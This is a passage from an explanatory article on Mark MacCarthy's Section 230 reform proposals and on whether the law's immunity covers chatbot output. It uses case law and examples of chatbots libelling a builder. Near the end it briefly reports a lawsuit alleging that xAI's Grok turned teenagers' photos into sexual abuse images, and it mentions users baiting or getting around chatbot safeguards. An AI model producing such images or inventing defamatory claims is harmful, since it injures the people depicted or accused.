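# Mark MacCarthy on Section 230 reform and whether it covers generative AI

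## What Section 230 says, and who Mark MacCarthy is

Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at the Brookings Institution and Georgetown University, argues that an online platform should keep its legal immunity for users' illegal posts only if it acts promptly on adequate complaints about them. He and Carl Schonander, a technology policy professional and former US diplomat, also argue that this immunity does not apply to generative AI services, such as chatbots, which compose new material in response to requests. MacCarthy would hold a chatbot's provider liable for advice that would make a human adviser liable.

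Section 230 (47 U.S.C. § 230) is a 1996 US law that generally shields online services from liability for content that others supply.

### Origins and text

David Inserra, who defends Section 230 in a 2026 paper for the Cato Institute, traces the law to two court rulings. In 1991, a company called Cubby sued the online service CompuServe for carrying a newsletter that Cubby considered libelous. The court dismissed the case because CompuServe was only a distributor and had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. In 1995, the brokerage Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy, another online service, over a message-board post that accused the firm and its president of fraud. Prodigy had content guidelines and removed posts that broke them. The court treated this as editorial control and held that Prodigy could be liable for the post as a publisher. The rulings meant that a service faced more legal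 risk if it moderated posts than if it didn't.

Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove that penalty and attached it to the Communications Decency Act, a law against indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down most of the act in 1997 on First Amendment grounds but left Section 230 in force.

The core of Section 230 is subsection (c)(1), a 26-word sentence that forbids courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" has supplied. In practice, almost any website, app or network counts as an interactive computer service. The words "publisher or speaker" echo defamation law, under which a newspaper that prints a libel is liable for it much as the writer is.

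Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that voluntarily and in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It also protects a service that gives other people tools to filter material themselves.

Platforms rarely rely on (c)(2), even though it appears to be the subsection for content they take down, with (c)(1) for content they leave up. MacCarthy (2021) explains why in *Back to the Future for Section 230 Reform*, drawing on Eric Goldman, whom he calls the law's best defender. A platform that pleads good faith under (c)(2) invites discovery, the slow and costly stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. Platforms therefore invoke (c)(1) for removals too. Courts have read it to cover anything a service does as a publisher, and it has no good-faith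 requirement. MacCarthy thinks this undercuts a favorite conservative proposal, to tighten the meaning of "good faith," because the change would alter a clause that platforms seldom use.

Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal prosecution or intellectual property claims, so copyright complaints fall under a separate law. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking through a law known as FOSTA.

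### What a defendant must show

Courts have turned (c)(1) into a three-part test, which Inserra traces to *Barnes v. Yahoo!*. Suppose a user of a home-renovation forum falsely writes that a named builder takes deposits and disappears, and the builder sues the forum's owner for defamation. The owner must first show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, and running a forum plainly qualifies. It must also show that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker. A defamation claim does, because the builder's complaint is that the owner published the accusation or left it up, whereas a claim that the owner never paid the builder for repairing its office would not. Finally, the owner must show that the accusation came from somebody else. A user wrote it, so the court dismisses the case.

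The builder can still sue the user if he can identify them. The same rule applies to the largest platforms. In an example from Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible, and Meta, Facebook's owner, is not.

Proving that content came from somebody else can be harder than it looks, because the statute defines "information content provider" broadly. Under subsection (f)(3), the term covers anyone responsible for the "creation or development" of information, even if only "in part". The words "in part" mean that a user and a service can both be providers of the same statement, and "development" means that a service can be a provider without having originated anything. Because (c)(1) covers only information from *another* provider, a service that shares responsibility for a statement has no immunity for it, however large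 the user's share. If the forum's owner writes the headline "Local builder robs pensioners" and pins it above the post, the owner is responsible for that headline like any other author.

### Material contribution

A literal reading of "development" could eliminate the whole immunity, because every forum supplies the text box, categories and ranking that shape how a post reaches readers. Courts use the material contribution test to separate this ordinary help from real co-authorship, based on whether the service contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

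The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, decided by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in 2008. Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing, and fair housing groups accused it of discrimination. As Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* (2026) recounts, the site required users to choose answers from drop-down menus. The site had also written the options. A service in that position can materially contribute to unlawful content even though users choose the answers.

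A forum owner who gives reviewers a blank text box contributes nothing to the accusation against the builder. But if the owner made every reviewer choose between "thief", "fraud" and "incompetent", the owner would have supplied the accusation.

The same distinction applies to editing. MacCarthy says the immunity covers platforms even when they edit users' material. Correcting the spelling of a post adds nothing unlawful to it, but a moderator who cuts the word "never" from "he never stole a deposit" creates the libel. According to Inserra, courts at first shielded Backpage, a classified advertising site, from claims over sex trafficking advertisements, but later rulings found that it had rewritten ads to obscure their illegality, which made it an information content provider.

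The test leaves room for argument about degree, and courts also have other tests. Cistulli (2026), in a University of Chicago law journal, describes a "neutral tools" test, which contrasts passive with active moderation. Generative AI makes the question of degree much harder to avoid. *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, describes a gray area between harmful content that a user generates, which the law covers, and content to which the company materially contributed, which it does not.

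### Losing immunity is not the same as losing the case

Immunity bars a claim. Without it, the claim goes ahead, but the plaintiff still has to prove it. In the forum case, the builder would have to prove that the accusation was false and damaging, and that the owner was legally at fault. CompuServe won its case in 1991, before Section 230 existed. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), families of people killed in attacks by the Islamic State argued that platforms had aided terrorism by letting the group's content spread. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies without deciding anything about Section 230, holding that failing to remove enough of the content did not amount to intentional help.

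Reformers often make this point about their own bills. MacCarthy quotes the explanation that accompanied the Safe Tech Act, a Democratic proposal to withdraw immunity for paid content, stalking, civil rights violations and several other matters. According to that explanation, the bill's changes "do not guarantee that platforms will be held liable" and only stop Section 230 from acting as a "categorical bar" to a victim's suit. He finds the same structure in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which was then a proposal. A platform that ignored an adequate notice would lose its exemption, and other laws would determine whether it owed anybody damages. He treats FOSTA as an exception because it created a new offense as well as removing protection.

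Changing Section 230 therefore does little about legal speech. The First Amendment protects most hate speech and disinformation, so people usually have no legal claim for the immunity to block. MacCarthy accepts this and says reform of the statute "is really about" liability for illegal speech and activity.

Defenders of the law reply that a lawsuit can ruin a small company even if the company would have won. By Inserra's figures, getting a suit dismissed at the outset usually costs between $15,000 and $40,000 and can reach $80,000. Discovery and a court battle can cost hundreds of thousands, according to a 2019 report he cites from Engine, a group that supports technology startups. A forum owner facing such bills might settle with the builder or delete the post without checking whether it was true. MacCarthy agrees that the main advantage of immunity is that it can end a case before it proceeds,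 but he objects that too much illegal material stays online as a result.

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense against liability and does not confer immunity from suit. A defendant can still win, sometimes early, but has no right to avoid the litigation itself. Mike Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objected that the judges had disregarded many of the court's own precedents, and that early dismissal of bad cases was the law's real benefit. Masnick opposes the ruling, but his practical concern is consistent with the cost figures. Despite the ruling, "immunity" remains the common word for the protection, and MacCarthy uses it.

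The distinction between immunity and liability matters a great deal to MacCarthy's views on AI. If Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's answer, a person harmed by that answer may sue, but the company is not automatically liable. There must still be a standard for deciding whether the company did something wrong. MacCarthy's proposal, the human-comparison standard, takes this from the law that already governs human advisers.

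### MacCarthy's career and writings

MacCarthy worked in Congress and then in industry before he wrote about platforms as a scholar. He handled telecommunications, broadcasting and cable on the staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Brookings' profile *Mark MacCarthy*. The committee has remained central to platform legislation, and in 2021 he pointed to a draft transparency bill from the chair of its consumer protection subcommittee. He was later senior vice president for public policy at Visa and then at the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group. His co-author Schonander also held senior positions there.

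MacCarthy is now a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings and at Georgetown Law's Institute for Technology Law and Policy. He has a doctorate in philosophy and teaches AI ethics, privacy, competition policy and the ethics of speech as an adjunct professor at Georgetown.

MacCarthy (2023) set out his general view of regulation in the book *Regulating Digital Industries*. He called for a single federal agency with authority over competition, privacy and speech in digital markets, arguing that these three goals sometimes conflict and one body should reconcile them. He acknowledged two large obstacles, the First Amendment and judges' hostility to the growth of regulatory agencies. Brookings, which published the book, discloses that AT&T and Microsoft are among its unrestricted donors.

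His preference for a regulator helps explain why he expects fairly little from Section 230. Some conservatives would grant immunity only to politically neutral platforms, and some progressives only to platforms with reasonable moderation practices. In 2021, MacCarthy called such conditions an "ineffective and indirect compliance mechanism." He argued that if Congress wants good conduct from platforms, it should require it directly and put a regulator in charge.

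His main texts on Section 230 and on liability for AI are three articles:

- March 2021, in Lawfare: MacCarthy proposed a notice-and-takedown system for platforms.
- August 2025, in Tech Policy Press: MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, set out the human-comparison standard.
- June 2026, in Tech Policy Press: Schonander and MacCarthy, urging Congress to pass an AI law, wrote that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI services.

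The documents of a March 2023 House hearing include a copy of MacCarthy's 2021 article, which appeared before ChatGPT and does not discuss AI. The 2025 article does discuss AI, covering product liability, professional licensing and free speech, but it never mentions Section 230. MacCarthy concedes in it that "more needs to be said". A company could escape the rule he proposes there if the statute covered a chatbot's answers. MacCarthy first claimed in the 2026 article that the statute does not cover them.

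## 2021 to 2026: his case for notice and takedown on platforms

MacCarthy published his proposal in March 2021, two months after the Capitol riot and the major platforms' removal of Donald Trump. Both parties wanted to change Section 230, for different reasons. MacCarthy warned that if Congress did nothing, the Supreme Court might act. Justice Clarence Thomas had written in 2020 that lower courts had stretched the immunity well past the statute's text. MacCarthy preferred new legislation to a regime "disguised as interpretation of a 25-year-old statutory text", and he proposed a notice-and-takedown system, reviving an idea that a federal appeals court had rejected in 1997.

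### The reforms he rejected

The most popular approach in 2021 was to carve out exceptions to Section 230 immunity. FOSTA, the exception for sex trafficking, had passed the Senate by 97 votes to 2. The Earn It Act, from Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Blumenthal, would have removed immunity for violations of child sexual abuse laws. Representative Anna Eshoo wanted to remove immunity when a platform amplified content connected to civil rights violations or international terrorism. Her bill was a response to *Force v. Facebook*, in which the Second Circuit held Facebook immune for recommending terrorists to one another.

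MacCarthy objected that each exception gives companies another boundary to argue over, because they must work out claim by claim whether they are still immune. He also argued that exceptions lag behind events, and quoted the law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, who call piecemeal reform "inevitably underinclusive". He expected Congress to face a new demand for an exception every time a court granted immunity for a new harm, and each exception would need its own bipartisan deal.

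FOSTA's later history supports his point about boundaries, because eight years after Congress wrote this exception to Section 230, parties were still fighting over whether the immunity applied. The law lets trafficking victims bring civil suits despite Section 230, but only if the conduct behind the claim amounts to the federal crime of sex trafficking. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), decided on November 3, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 still barred a trafficking claim against Meta. The plaintiff alleged that Meta had failed to ban traffickers from Instagram and that its algorithms had connected them with vulnerable users. The court treated both allegations as complaints about users' content.

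MacCarthy also opposed making immunity depend on political neutrality or reasonable moderation. The threat of losing immunity would be weak, because the loss matters only when somebody has a legal claim to bring, and a user who thinks a platform is biased usually has none. He proposed instead a law requiring platforms to follow their own content rules. Arbitrators would settle disputes, as they do for complaints against stockbrokers under the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.

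He proposed a separate law for transparency for a similar reason. Changes to immunity barely affect how platforms handle legal speech, but a transparency law can cover this without making anyone liable for that speech. MacCarthy pointed to a section of the 2020 PACT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, that would have done this without changing Section 230.

### Zeran v. America Online

After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats and sued AOL. According to the lecture slides *US Legal Framework for Content Moderation*, he alleged that AOL had taken unreasonably long to remove the posts, refused to publish retractions and failed to screen for similar posts.

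Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL as a publisher but left the older liability of distributors in place. Under that rule, a bookseller who doesn't know that a book is libelous is generally safe, but one who has been told can be liable for continuing to sell it. Inserra, writing for the Cato Institute, says the 1991 CompuServe ruling had in effect applied this rule to online services, since a complaint would have given CompuServe reason to know about the libel.

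The Fourth Circuit rejected Zeran's argument in 1997, holding that distributor liability was merely one form of publisher liability. It gave two practical reasons for refusing to make immunity depend on notice:

- Congress wanted services to police themselves. A service that investigated its own message boards would keep discovering material it could be sued over, so it would be safer not to look.
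- Services would remove too much. With a flood of complaints, and no liability for deleting a post, they would have a "natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification".

MacCarthy accepts that *Zeran* is settled law but says it was a mistake in 1997 and is bad policy today. He thinks a notice system would police illegal content far more effectively than a rule that immunizes companies when they fail to act, and that its risks to free speech are manageable.

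He says much less about the court's worry over self-policing. His design partly answers it, because the duty to act is triggered by a formal complaint, not by a platform finding an illegal post through its own moderation. But the laws he wants to copy go further. US copyright law also withdraws protection from a service that knows of an infringement without being told, or that ignores obvious signs of one. If Congress copied that clause, what a platform found on its own would again count against it. Brookings' *The long reach of Taamneh* describes a similar danger in current law, where platforms will have a reason to moderate less if courts accept that moderation gives them guilty knowledge. The EU's Digital Services Act has a clause protecting voluntary investigations, and an American version would probably need one too.

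### How his system would work

Under MacCarthy's proposal, a platform would keep its immunity unless it received an adequate complaint about illegal material and failed to act quickly. It would not have to check posts before publication. The largest platforms could build on the complaint systems they already run.

He took most of the details from two laws. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects platforms that remove infringing material after a complaint. The complaint must identify the copied work, include a statement of good faith, and declare under penalty of perjury that the sender is authorized to act for the copyright owner. The user who posted the material can respond with a counter-notice. The platform must then restore the material unless the complainant goes to court, within 10 days by MacCarthy's account.

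The Digital Services Act applies a similar rule to illegal content in general. A complaint must explain why the material is illegal. Users can appeal the removal of their posts to the platform, an outside dispute body or a court.

MacCarthy would adopt the safeguards in both laws and require complaints to cite the statute that the material violates. He also listed measures that Congress could consider:

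- liability for wrongful removal
- action against repeat offenders and against groups that abuse the complaint process
- a trusted reviewer program, which would give priority to complaints from verified users
- a limit to the largest platforms, which create the greatest risks and can afford to handle complaints

### The Grindr example

MacCarthy illustrated the proposal with *Herrick v. Grindr*. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on Grindr, a dating app, to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick said he had complained to the company dozens of times. He sued Grindr, alleging that the app was defective because it had no effective system to prevent harassment and threats to physical safety. The trial court held Grindr immune, and the Second Circuit agreed in 2019.

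Under MacCarthy's system, Grindr would still be immune for everything that happened before the first adequate complaint, no matter how many men had already arrived. After the complaint, it would keep its immunity if it quickly blocked the harassment. If it did nothing, Herrick could sue, but he would still have to show that some other law made Grindr responsible.

Notice and takedown might not solve a problem like Herrick's. The former boyfriend could open a new profile the day after Grindr deleted the old one. MacCarthy writes of blocking "the harmful activity", which suggests a broader duty than deleting a single profile, but a DMCA complaint covers only the material it identifies. The former boyfriend could also file a counter-notice claiming that the profile was genuine, and Herrick would then have to go to court to keep it down. And if Congress applied the system only to the largest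 platforms, it might not cover Grindr, which is far smaller than Facebook or YouTube.

### The over-removal objection

MacCarthy concedes that every form of notice liability creates some incentive to remove too much, but he argues that current law leaves too much illegal material online. He also argues that safeguards have made the copyright system "tolerable" for more than two decades and should limit the risks of a broader system.

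A participant in a Justice Department event gave an example of the problem, according to the notes in *DOJ Section 230 Roundtable, afternoon* (2020). Someone criticizes Scientology in a comment on a blog, and Scientology complains. The blogger is in no position to judge the complaint and takes the comment down. MacCarthy's safeguards would let the commenter object, but only by risking a lawsuit from a wealthy opponent, and few people would do that for a blog comment.

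Evidence from copyright takedowns supports both sides. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine. In about 4 percent, the targeted material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. More than a quarter were questionable for other reasons. Most requests therefore looked sound, but at that scale even a 4 percent error rate means millions of bad requests. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, unscrupulous businesses routinely misuse takedown notices against competitors. Johnson and Castro also warn, in *How Other Countries Have Dealt With Intermediary Liability* (2021), that laws that base liability on what a service knows can encourage it to take down too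 much.

A broader system would probably lead to more mistakes than the copyright one. A platform can often compare a video with the film it is said to copy, but it can't tell from a review whether a builder kept a customer's deposit. The perjury penalty would help less than it seems to, because under the DMCA it covers the sender's authority to complain and not whether the material is illegal. Rustad and Koenig's own notice-and-takedown proposal, published in the *Nevada Law Journal* (2023), included remedies for frivolous requests. MacCarthy's proposed liability for wrongful removal would do more to balance a platform's incentives, but it might conflict with the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said a platform's choices about what to include in its main feeds can be protected expression.

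Another option is to remove immunity only after a court has found the material illegal, as the PACT Act would have done. Stanford CIS (2020), an internet law center, considered this clearer than some other tests of what a platform knows, and noted that many courts and human rights experts had settled on it. Waiting for a ruling would protect the blogger, but it would do little for someone in Herrick's position, with strangers arriving at his door every day. Court orders can also be unreliable. The participant who gave the Scientology example said that some libel judgments were provably obtained by fraud.

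Congress adopted notice and takedown for intimate images published without the subject's consent in the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Platforms must remove these images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed the act by 409 votes to 2, which supports MacCarthy's belief that the two parties could agree on notice and takedown. But Congress left out most of his safeguards, including a counter-notice procedure and a duty to restore lawful material. The act also protects platforms that remove images in good faith, even if the images turn out to be legal. A platform therefore risks a penalty for leaving an image up and almost nothing for deleting it, the imbalance that worried the judges in *Zeran*. The removal duty took effect only in May 2026, so the copyright system remains the better source of evidence on how often such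 laws go wrong.

### The proposal in his 2023 book

MacCarthy kept the proposal in his book *Regulating Digital Industries*, which Brookings published seven months after the House hearing whose record includes his 2021 article. The book's chapter on social media has a section called "Notice Liability", alongside sections on transparency, access to data for researchers and dispute resolution. Just Security's review, *An Optimist’s Guide to Reining In Big Tech*, lists liability after notice among the parts of the Digital Services Act that MacCarthy wants in US law.

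The main change is that MacCarthy gives notice and takedown less emphasis. It was his central proposal in 2021, but in the book it is one of several rules for social media within a larger plan for a digital regulator. At the launch event, he called transparency "the key idea" in content moderation and predicted that it would account for most of the progress against what he calls information disorder. This fits the division he made in 2021, in which transparency rules cover legal speech and notice liability covers illegal material. Christopher Lewis, president of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, said at the event that the book's discussion of Section 230 had challenged some of his own thinking.

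### Congress and the courts

MacCarthy was right in 2021 that pressure would move to the courts, but the Supreme Court has not narrowed Section 230 as he thought it might. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), which came too late for his book to discuss, the Court declined to decide whether the law protects a platform's recommendations.

Some members of Congress moved from proposing exceptions to Section 230 to proposing its repeal on a set date. In May 2024, Representatives Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone released a draft bill to end the law after 2025. In December 2025, Senators Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill to repeal it two years after enactment. Supporters hope that a deadline will force the companies to negotiate a replacement. If the law expired without one, courts could return to the rules of the early 1990s. Under the CompuServe decision, a service that ignored a complaint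 could again be held liable, without the counter-notices and penalties that MacCarthy wants.

Plaintiffs have made headway with design-defect claims, the kind that failed against Grindr. They blame product features, such as weak age checks or tools that encourage compulsive use, rather than particular posts. In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 bars such a claim if the duty the company allegedly broke would require it to monitor users' content. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, decided two months after MacCarthy's article appeared, the court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents alleged that the filter had encouraged the reckless driving that killed their sons.

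By June 2026, a young woman had won a verdict in Los Angeles against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves. That distinction is the central dispute in these cases because a feed can't addict anyone without content.

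The same month, Schonander and MacCarthy wrote that recent decisions on addictive design and child exploitation "have begun to bypass" Section 230 by punishing companies for defective designs rather than for users' speech. They also cited a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union under which, by their summary, a service loses its exemption from liability if it uses an algorithm in relation to the information it transmits. They presented the decisions and the ruling as part of a reaction against the immunity of the 1990s, which they did not want lawmakers to repeat for AI.

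In the American cases, this change has only begun. In *Doe v. Facebook*, the Ninth Circuit refused to let a plaintiff avoid Section 230 by blaming Instagram's recommendation algorithms, though it revived part of a suit that also included design-defect and failure-to-warn claims. In March 2026, a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action over scam investment ads because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the ads, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

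### California v. Meta

The August 2026 ruling that Section 230 is only a defense to liability came from the largest group of design cases. Thousands of lawsuits, including some by state attorneys general and school districts, accuse Meta of encouraging addictive behavior and failing to verify users' ages, among other things. The trial judge let some claims proceed and held that Section 230 blocked others. Meta appealed immediately.

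A party in federal court normally cannot appeal until the final judgment. EPIC, a privacy organization, explains that appeals at every stage would make cases longer and more expensive. A narrow exception covers rulings that an appeals court could not effectively review later. Meta argued that the exception applied because a right to avoid trial is worthless once the trial is over.

In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 does not provide immunity from suit. Meta relied on a clause stating that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. The judges read this as a rule about which law prevails and pointed out that Congress has used the words "immune from suit" in other statutes. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

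Writing for the EFF, Cope criticized the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026). She cited the 2008 *Roommates.com* ruling, in which a larger panel of the same court said that Section 230 must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The August opinion cites *Roommates.com* several times but never discusses that passage. Cope expects services to delete more speech to avoid the expense of litigation.

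The decision weakens what MacCarthy in 2021 called the law's major advantage for platforms, an early end to lawsuits. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset, as they did with the trafficking claim and the scam advertisements. But a platform that loses this early argument must now usually go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 protected it. It can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal sooner, but the judge refused when Meta asked earlier in the same litigation.

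This also makes the over-removal objection to MacCarthy's own proposal stronger than it was in 2021. Under notice and takedown, immunity would depend on whether a complaint was adequate and whether the platform responded quickly enough. Those are often questions of fact, which a judge can't easily settle at the start of a case. A platform that rejected a bad complaint might have to litigate for years to prove it was right, while deleting the post would cost it almost nothing. The Cato Institute (2022) notes that small platforms can least afford repeated lawsuits. MacCarthy suggested restricting his proposal to the largest platforms only as an option, but after *California v. Meta* that restriction looks nearly necessary.

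## 2023 to 2026: whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot says

ChatGPT was less than three months old when the Supreme Court heard argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023. The family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks had sued Google because YouTube recommended Islamic State videos. They argued that a platform becomes a provider of users' content when it uses algorithms to select and display it. Justice Neil Gorsuch brought up AI as a comparison, saying that a program that writes poems or polemics produces something that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and that Section 230 does not protect it. He then said "Let's assume that's right" and returned to recommendations. His remark has no legal force, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

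Matt Perault, who now heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took up the question the next day. In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, Perault (2023) expected courts to treat companies that deploy large language models as information content providers. He pointed out that ChatGPT drafts text itself, whereas Twitter does not draft its users' tweets and most Google results only identify existing websites. He allowed that a model might keep the protection if it only ranked search results or chose which passage of a page to highlight.

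Perault did not welcome his conclusion, because he feared that companies would restrict their products and that startups could not afford the lawsuits. He suggested that Congress give language models a narrow immunity, perhaps for two years, while researchers studied what the models produced.

The law's two authors, Wyden and Cox (2023), read its text the same way. They wrote that it does not protect anyone who creates content "even in part", and that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". Their view is good evidence of what they intended, but courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after it passed.

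### MacCarthy's answer

In their June 2026 article, Schonander and MacCarthy wrote that Section 230 does not apply to companies providing generative AI services because it "protects only user speech, not the content produced in part by AI companies". They called this "generally acknowledged" and spent one sentence on it before discussing what Congress should do.

They did not explain how they got there from the statute. But "in part" echoes the definition of an information content provider, and an argument built on that definition would go like this. The steps are a reconstruction, not something MacCarthy has published:

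1. Subsection (c)(1) covers only information that *another* information content provider supplied.
2. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it.
3. An AI company is responsible, at least in part, for what its model writes.
4. The company is therefore a provider of the answer and has no immunity for it.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, defended that step before a Senate committee. He argued that the company is responsible "in significant measure" for the output because it selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the parameters under which the model runs (Carson 2026, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*).

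Under the material contribution test, a company loses Section 230 protection only if it contributed to what makes an answer unlawful, and helping to produce the answer does not always do that. MacCarthy's sentence leaves this out. Its reference to "companies" is also too broad, because the same company can write one statement and only carry another. "Only user speech" is too narrow, since the statute also covers material from other outside sources, such as a newspaper's website.

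### Four answers about a builder

These differences matter once a chatbot can search the web. Suppose a homeowner asks such a chatbot whether the builder from the earlier forum example is reliable.

If the chatbot quotes a libelous forum post word for word and links to it, the AI company is only repeating what the forum user wrote, much as a search engine would. The company probably keeps its immunity, although MacCarthy's sentence, read literally, would deny it. Even here, immunity is not certain, because the Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation algorithm. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that the same reasoning could threaten other AI features.

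The chatbot might instead get the post wrong. The forum user wrote that the builder took a deposit and finished two months late, but the chatbot reports that he took the deposit and never came back. The model added the damaging part. The Fourth Circuit's decision in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* points toward liability here. Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* that the court refused immunity where a company's own processing of public records had allegedly produced the errors. Courts will probably see more such disputes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two suits alleging that AI summaries overstated the accusations in published documents.

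It is harder to decide whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's accurate summary of a false forum post. The chatbot's wording is new, but the falsehood came from the forum user. MacCarthy's "produced in part" standard would remove Section 230 immunity, while the material contribution test might preserve it.

Finally, the chatbot might invent a fraud conviction that appears nowhere on the web. No other provider supplied the accusation, and the homeowner only asked a question. MacCarthy's argument is strongest here, and his one sentence is enough to decide whether Section 230 applies.

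### Chatbot text on a platform

If the homeowner pastes the invented conviction into a Facebook post, Meta keeps its immunity because it is hosting a user's post. Carson, who opposes immunity for AI companies, accepts that Section 230 may still protect a platform that hosts content users made with AI. The builder could still try to sue the chatbot's provider over the original answer.

The homeowner might have a defense under Section 230, which protects users as well as services. In 2006 the California Supreme Court held that it covered a woman who had reposted someone else's article. If MacCarthy is right that the AI company is a provider of the text, the homeowner could argue that the text came from "another" provider. That argument would be much weaker for a user who had told the chatbot to write an accusation, because that user helped create it.

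Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, combines the two roles. Users who see a war video can ask Grok in a reply whether it is real. Villanueva treats the video and Grok's answer as separate pieces of information. X has a strong claim to immunity for a video that a user uploaded, but a weaker one for Grok's statement that the video is genuine, because X's own system produced that statement. If Grok only pointed to outside news reports, X could argue that Grok was a neutral tool.

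Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reported that the case could test the boundaries of Section 230. If a user supplied the photo and the request, the statute's phrase "in part" would matter a great deal, because the user and xAI may both have contributed to what made the image illegal.

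### The argument for immunity

In March 2023, Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, made the fullest case against Perault in a Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it and that OpenAI does not encourage unlawful prompts. She compared the prompt box to the "additional comments" box on Roommates.com. The Ninth Circuit granted the site immunity for that open text field but not for its drop-down menus.

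Miers also argued that ChatGPT's output derives from text that other people put online. Courts had already protected search engines that process such text. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, the Sixth Circuit held Google immune for the automatically generated snippets under its search results. In *Obado v. Magedson*, a court extended the protection to autocomplete, reasoning that a suggested search term shows only that other sites and users have connected a name with that term. Miers accepted that OpenAI would probably lose the immunity if it hard-coded unlawful answers into ChatGPT.

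She also worried that, without immunity, users could bait a chatbot into an unlawful answer and then sue over it, and that independent developers could not afford to defend themselves.

The comparison with Roommates.com has a serious flaw, because that site's comments box displayed offending words the user had typed, while a chatbot's offending words appear in its reply to the user's question. For example, someone who asks whether a builder is reliable has contributed nothing to a false claim that he is a convicted fraudster.

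The search cases are closer, but a snippet consists of words from the page it describes, while a chatbot composes new sentences. Daily Journal argues that the "remix" defense should fail if a plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist in any form until the chatbot published it. It also borrows law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, rearrange words they have come across when they speak.

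Volokh also objects that the libeled person would have nobody to sue. When a forum user libels the builder, the builder can sue that user. If Section 230 covered an invented answer, Volokh wrote in a passage that Reason quotes, it would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". MacCarthy's reading at least leaves somebody answerable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains why the statute fits chatbots badly: the user did not write the answer, the developer did not produce that specific response, and the model is not a legal person.

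Miers has since changed her position. In the comments under her 2023 article, she said the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and put more weight on the user's prompt. By January 2026 she had told Reason that AI providers are at least partial creators of their systems' output, which places them outside Section 230. She still finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them, and she thinks generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

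The remaining case is a user who tells a chatbot to write that the builder is a thief. The user makes the accusation, and the model supplies the wording and perhaps some invented detail. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether Section 230 applies. The closest American rulings involve advertisers.

### What courts have decided

In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over scam ads that used his likeness. A federal district court in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. It accepted that Meta might have contributed to the ads' illegality by optimizing their appearance to attract more engagement.

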